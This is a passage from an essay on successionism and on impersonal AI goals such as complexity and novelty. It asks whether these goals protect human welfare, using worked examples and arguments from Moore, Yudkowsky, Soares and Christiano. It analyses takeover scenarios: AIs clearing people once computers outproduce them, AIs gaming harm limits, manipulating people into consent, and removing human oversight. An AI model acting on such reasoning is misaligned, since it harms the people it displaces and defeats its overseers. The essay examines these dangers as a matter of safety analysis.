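The post recommends some territoriality, meaning that people may protect themselves and their descendants without having to prove that this is best for the universe. The same reader objected that an AI could use this principle to claim all of space, so it would favour whoever was strongest. A rule that everyone keeps what they already have would block that claim. But as the reader also pointed out, it wouldn't stop people from gradually selling or surrendering their influence to AIs.

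Another reader thought the post had misunderstood potentia. The reader described it as a process in which life becomes more complex while respecting people's individuality, rather than a quantity to increase without limit, but didn't attribute this view to Faggella. For this reader, the important question is what kind of process should shape the future. The reader also warned that permanent human control might cause enormous suffering among AIs. The reader's version of potentia escapes most of the objections to maximizing because it adds respect for individuals, which Faggella's range of powers for persisting doesn't include. That respect would protect people even if evolution slowed down.

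Critics have also tried to explain why successionism spreads. One explanation is that many people who build AI believe both that it could end humanity and that they are good people. A story in which the successor is humanity's noble heir relieves that tension, so it can spread whether or not it is true. Others replied that the same kind of explanation could discredit the fear of AI, which offers believers the thrill of secret and important knowledge. They are right that a motive for believing something doesn't make it false. But AI developers still have reason to check the argument for successionism with extra care, because they gain the most from accepting it.

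Some of the disagreement is about loyalty. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly certain, but objects to choosing one over our own descendants on the grounds that it would be better. The essay compares this to chimpanzees raising llamas that become wise and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. By contrast, our chimpanzee-like ancestors continued their own line as they gradually became human. The comparison won't persuade someone who feels no closer to people living 10,000 years from now than to future AIs, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the disagreement.

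A compromise would give each side a share of space. In 2026, Forethought published an argument for handing decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on morality. It suggests that current values could govern the surrounding region of space while the AIs produce as much value as possible farther away. If that region were our galaxy, humans would keep more than 100 billion stars and give up billions of other galaxies. Many people on both sides might accept that. But the agreement would have to hold for as long as the AIs were stronger than the humans. If the distant AIs competed with one another, those that left our galaxy alone would also give up resources that their rivals could take. Bostrom would say that only a singleton could enforce the agreement.

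## Whose welfare these goals protect

If AIs agreed to leave our galaxy to humans, they might keep the agreement because they cared about the people here, or because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. People would be safe in both cases, but in the second they would be safe only until the AIs stood to gain more than they lost.

Goals for AI differ in the same way. A goal's protection is built in if harm to people or other moral patients lowers the score by definition. It is conditional if the goal rewards something else and people happen to be the most efficient way of getting it.

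### How long conditional protection lasts

Suppose an AI earns 10 points a year from a valley full of people. Computers in their place would earn 1 point a year now, but the best available computers double their output every two years. After eight years they would earn 16 points a year, 6 more than the people. If clearing the valley uses up 600 points, the AI would need a century to make up the loss at that rate, so it might wait. After 20 years the people would still earn 10 points a year, but computers would earn 1,024, and the AI would make up the loss in about seven months.

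Horses had this kind of protection. Around 1920, Americans kept more than 25 million horses and mules, mostly for work. In 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them, they kept only about 3 million. Many of the remaining horses belonged to people who liked horses.

When a goal's definition protects people, the protection lasts longer than it otherwise would, but it covers only what the definition mentions. For instance, an AI that maximizes human empowerment has to give people options but doesn't have to make them happy.

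| Goal | Kind of protection | What the definition itself protects |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity, sophistication, logical depth | Conditional | No one |
| Novelty, prediction error, information gain, compression progress | Conditional | No one |
| The AI's own empowerment | Conditional | No one |
| Computing capacity, energy use, growth | Conditional | No one |
| Open-endedness with the AI as observer | Conditional | No one |
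| Continued evolution | Conditional | No one in particular |
| Open-endedness with a human observer | Partly built in | One person's ability to learn |
| The share of matter in human form | Partly built in | Human bodies |
| The amount of consciousness | Partly built in | Experience, pleasant or not |
| A conscious successor with great potentia | Partly built in | The successor's awareness |
| Human empowerment | Partly built in | People's options |

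No row says "welfare", which matters less if a world can be good without being good for anyone.

### Can a world be good with nobody in it?

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered the things people commonly call good, such as beauty and knowledge, and concluded that none of them is good apart from some consciousness or feeling. He thought nobody would find it rational to create beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate.

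Moore replied to Sidgwick in *Principia Ethica* by imagining two worlds. One has the finest mountains, rivers and sunsets that anyone can picture, and the other is a heap of filth. Nobody has ever seen or can ever see either world. Moore held that it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should do what we could to produce it instead of the other.

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth, who knows that nobody will come after him and sets about destroying every living thing he can reach, painlessly if possible. Routley was attacking the principle that people may do as they like if they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man doesn't violate this principle, yet most people feel that he acts wrongly. Many still feel this if he destroys only plants, which presumably can't suffer.

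Luciano Floridi's information ethics, which he began to develop in the late 1990s, extends moral worth to everything that exists. He regards each thing as an information object with at least a minimal claim to respect. He calls the destruction or corruption of these objects "entropy" (not the entropy of physics), and his most basic rule is not to cause it. In one of his examples, a boy amuses himself by smashing the windscreens of wrecked cars at a dump. Nobody loses anything, but Floridi thinks the boy fails to respect the objects. The claim of a wrecked car is weak, so a recycler with a good reason may still crush it.

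Someone who agrees with Sidgwick can explain these reactions without giving value to empty worlds. Anyone who pictures Moore's beautiful world is observing it in imagination, though the example is supposed to exclude observers. The last man's act may seem wrong because wanton destruction shows bad character. We can remove his character from the case by imagining that lightning burns the last forest after everyone has died. Many people still feel that something is lost, but the feeling is probably weaker.

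Moore came closer to Sidgwick's view. Later in *Principia Ethica* he wrote that beauty alone has negligible value compared with the awareness of beauty, and in *Ethics* (1912) he doubted that anything could be good in itself unless it included both some feeling and some other form of consciousness.

The thought experiments do show that it isn't absurd to care about a world without inhabitants. They are much weaker support for an impersonal goal, because welfare is zero on both sides of Moore's comparison and nearly so in Routley's. An AI that maximized complexity would also have to choose between an inhabited world and a more complex empty one. If W is welfare and C is complexity, someone who accepts the thought experiments might write the value of a world as

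V = W + εC

where ε is greater than zero. Nothing in the examples says whether ε is large enough to justify giving up a single life.

It is also unclear whether the arguments from Moore, Routley and Floridi are about complexity. Moore appeals to beauty, Routley to life, and Floridi to mere existence. A heap of filth may well take more bits to describe than a calm lake under a clear sky, so an AI that maximized Kolmogorov complexity might prefer Moore's ugly world.

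### Novelty as part of a good life

Moore also held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, an unseen painting and a mind staring at a blank wall might each be worth 1, while a mind enjoying the painting is worth 100. An AI that cared only about paintings would use its materials to make two unseen paintings instead of one painting and one viewer.

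On this view, complexity and novelty matter a great deal as parts of good lives and very little elsewhere. Much of novelty's appeal as a goal is that a future without discovery sounds bleak. The view explains that reaction without implying that discovery is enough to make a future good.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the best-known case that the parts depend on one another. It imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one:

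| What is missing | What the future contains |
|---|---|
| Boredom | One highly optimized experience, repeated until the end of time |
| Concern for whether feelings match reality | The feeling of discovering things, finding love and helping friends, while none of this happens |
| Concern for subjective experience | Real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them |

Yudkowsky is not certain that the last case is possible, because he doesn't fully understand consciousness. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities to preserve. He thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved only these three.

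One might expect every intelligent agent to get bored, since an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options. But an agent that explores only as a means has no reason to continue once further searching costs more than it is likely to gain. Suppose a mind will live for a million days, about 2,700 years, and each new experience has a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it tries something new every day for n days and then repeats the best thing it has found, its expected total is

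n/2 + (1,000,000 − n) × n/(n + 1)

The total is highest when n is about 1,413, so the mind explores for just under four years and spends the remaining 99.86% of its life repeating one experience. A person would want new experiences long after that, even if most of them were worse. Yudkowsky concludes that the human form of boredom, which makes us seek novelty for its own sake, is a product of our particular evolution.

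The example of boredom is therefore good evidence that novelty is one of the things worth wanting. It also counts against making novelty the only goal, because an AI that sought nothing else would have no reason to preserve sympathy or consciousness.

Yudkowsky goes further and says that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". The examples don't establish this. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would consider endlessly repeated bliss an excellent future, and people who disagree might still rate it well above an empty universe. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the full argument relies on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts, and that he is mostly stating its conclusion.

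People differ in how much they value things like novelty, solitude and tradition. If omitting a small part of what people value ruins a future under hard optimization, one person's ideal future might be nearly worthless to another. So either value is less fragile than Yudkowsky claims, or giving an AI "human values" is not enough until someone decides how to combine different people's values.

### What an AI with alien goals might create

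*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* notes that some people reject the whole problem because they think constraining our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines such a person calling him a provincial who wants to bind the future to the prejudices of one species. He answers that a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could never understand would delight him. But he thinks this delight is itself a human value, which an AI built to make paperclips would not share.

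Soares defends the same position in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He hopes that people will live alongside conscious machines that have their own desires and joys. But he expects an AI built without great care to produce something dull instead, and he doubts that such an AI would be conscious. He therefore disagrees with successionists who trust that whatever comes next will be worthwhile.

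Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is less sure. He points out that people who welcome AI successors tend to compare them to children, when they could as easily compare them to corporations. An automated PepsiCo that spread through space maximizing profit, or some distorted version of profit, might be valuable in itself, but this is far from obvious. Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs could recover about 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building them, though he said further thought might move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

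*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that pessimists often have a stereotype in mind, the paperclip maximizer. This is a fair warning, because writers chose paperclips as something almost everyone agrees is worthless, so the example isn't evidence of how likely an AI is to have worthless goals. But the objection applies less to the goals in the table, because we can work out what would score highest under each definition without relying on a stereotype, as we did when we found that an archive and an enormous computer would score highest for logical depth.

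Whether an AI would create anything valuable is a separate question from whether it would spare existing people. In the discussion of Soares's post, Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. But he disputes that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He argues that people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that an AI might too.

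Even very slight concern for humans could be enough for an AI to spare them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

Soares replies to Christiano that an AI's weak concern for people might take the wrong form. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them develop into creatures that understand friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to remake people according to its own ideals. Christiano answers that someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will usually try something else. Another participant thinks an uncertain helper could leave the creature alone.

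That reply works if the AI cares about what people want rather than about some improved version of them. The reply doesn't rule out the AI having other weak preferences. One participant asks why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of enjoyment in exercising power over others. Christiano accepts that an AI's preferences might conflict with ours and says he is arguing only against the idea that it would be indifferent.

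An AI designed only to maximize complexity would be indifferent to welfare, so a gain in complexity of one part in a trillion would be reason enough to remove everyone. If even slight concern for welfare would change that, a designer might keep complexity as the main goal and give welfare some weight.

### Dividing resources between welfare and complexity

Let r be the share of resources that an AI devotes to welfare, and let 1 − r be the share it devotes to complexity. A simple mixed goal adds the two:

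S = a·r + b·k·(1 − r)

Here a and b are the weights the designer chooses, and k is how many units of complexity the AI can get from the resources that would produce one unit of welfare. Each additional unit of r changes the score by a − bk, however large r already is. The AI therefore devotes all its resources to welfare if a is greater than bk, and to complexity if a is smaller.

Another way to combine them uses logarithms:

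S = a·log(r) + b·log(1 − r)

The first resources devoted to either purpose now count for much more than later ones. The score is highest where a small change in r makes no difference to it:

a/r = b/(1 − r), so r = a/(a + b)

If the designer gives welfare a weight of 9 and complexity a weight of 1, welfare gets 90% of the resources. The value of k doesn't matter, because log(k(1 − r)) equals log(k) + log(1 − r), and changing r doesn't affect log(k).

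| Complexity per unit of welfare forgone (k) | Welfare's share with a simple sum | Welfare's share with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 90% |

With the simple sum, a modest improvement in computers can take people from having everything to having nothing. This is the valley again, even though the goal now mentions welfare. (If some places suit people better than computers, the AI would decide place by place, and people might keep the places where computers work badly.)

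The logarithmic version is much safer and is probably the best way to make complexity an AI's goal. Even a small weight on welfare could give people a lot. If welfare had a weight of 1 and complexity a weight of 999, people would get 0.1% of the resources, and 0.1% of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight the Earth receives now.

It still has faults. Every real plan has some chance of ending with r = 0, perhaps through an accident that kills everyone. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every plan has an average score of minus infinity and the AI can't rank them. A designer could use log(r + d) instead, where d is a small constant, but this makes the penalty for extinction finite, so protection becomes conditional again. With equal weights and d set to one millionth, the AI would let everyone die if that made its remaining resources about 250,000 times as good at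 producing complexity.

The formula also divides resources without restricting how each share is used. If the most efficient way to produce complexity involved conscious programs that suffered, the AI could run them with the resources allotted to complexity. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the formula subtract suffering wherever it occurred. The designer would also need a measure of welfare that stayed accurate under hard optimization, or the AI might devote 90% of its resources to something that only resembled welfare.

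### Maximize complexity but harm no one

A designer who doesn't want to trade people against complexity at all could impose a firm limit. The AI would choose the plan x that maximizes C(x), the complexity it produces, subject to

hᵢ(x) = 0 for every individual i

where hᵢ(x) is the harm that the plan does to individual i. Unlike the simple sum, this rule would protect people however productive computers became.

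People's protection comes entirely from the limit. They would have the same protection if the goal were paperclips instead of complexity, and none if the goal were complexity without the limit. Complexity may still make the rest of the universe more interesting than paperclips would.

The limit's effect therefore depends on what counts as harm and who counts as an individual. A designer who wanted to protect animals and conscious programs would have to count them as individuals. Future people are harder to protect. Suppose the AI provides entertainment so delightful that couples have only one child on average. Each generation is half as large as the one before, so a population of eight billion falls below one after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Everyone got what they chose, and people who were never born do not exist to be harmed. Once nobody is left, the limit no longer restricts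 the AI, just as the rule that Routley attacked does not restrict the last man.

The designer also has to say what harm is measured against. If letting someone die of a curable disease is not harm, the AI may ignore an epidemic while it builds computers. If it is harm, the AI has to cure everyone it can, and the limit becomes a goal of promoting health that could take up most of the AI's effort.

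Rules that limit risk cause similar trouble. An AI forbidden to take any chance of harming someone could not send a lorry full of medicine down a road. If the rule instead allowed any action with less than a one in a million chance of killing someone, the AI could take a billion such actions and kill nearly 1,000 people.

Ordinary people stay well within the limits of rules like these, but an AI optimizing hard for its goal would have a reason to go as far as the rules allowed. If the definition treated a 1% loss of sunlight as harmless, the AI would take the full 1%. If consent cancelled harm, it would look for the easiest way to obtain consent, which might be manipulation. A definition precise enough to prevent this would have to include much of the detailed account of human interests that the impersonal goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

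Defenders can point out that societies already manage with imperfect limits. The laws that limit how companies pursue profit can never be complete, but courts interpret them and legislators close loopholes. The same arrangement might work for an AI if people could see what it was doing, decide what counted as harm and make it stop. The limit would then depend on people keeping those powers, and an AI whose goal was more complexity would have a reason to take them away unless taking them also counted as harm under the limit.
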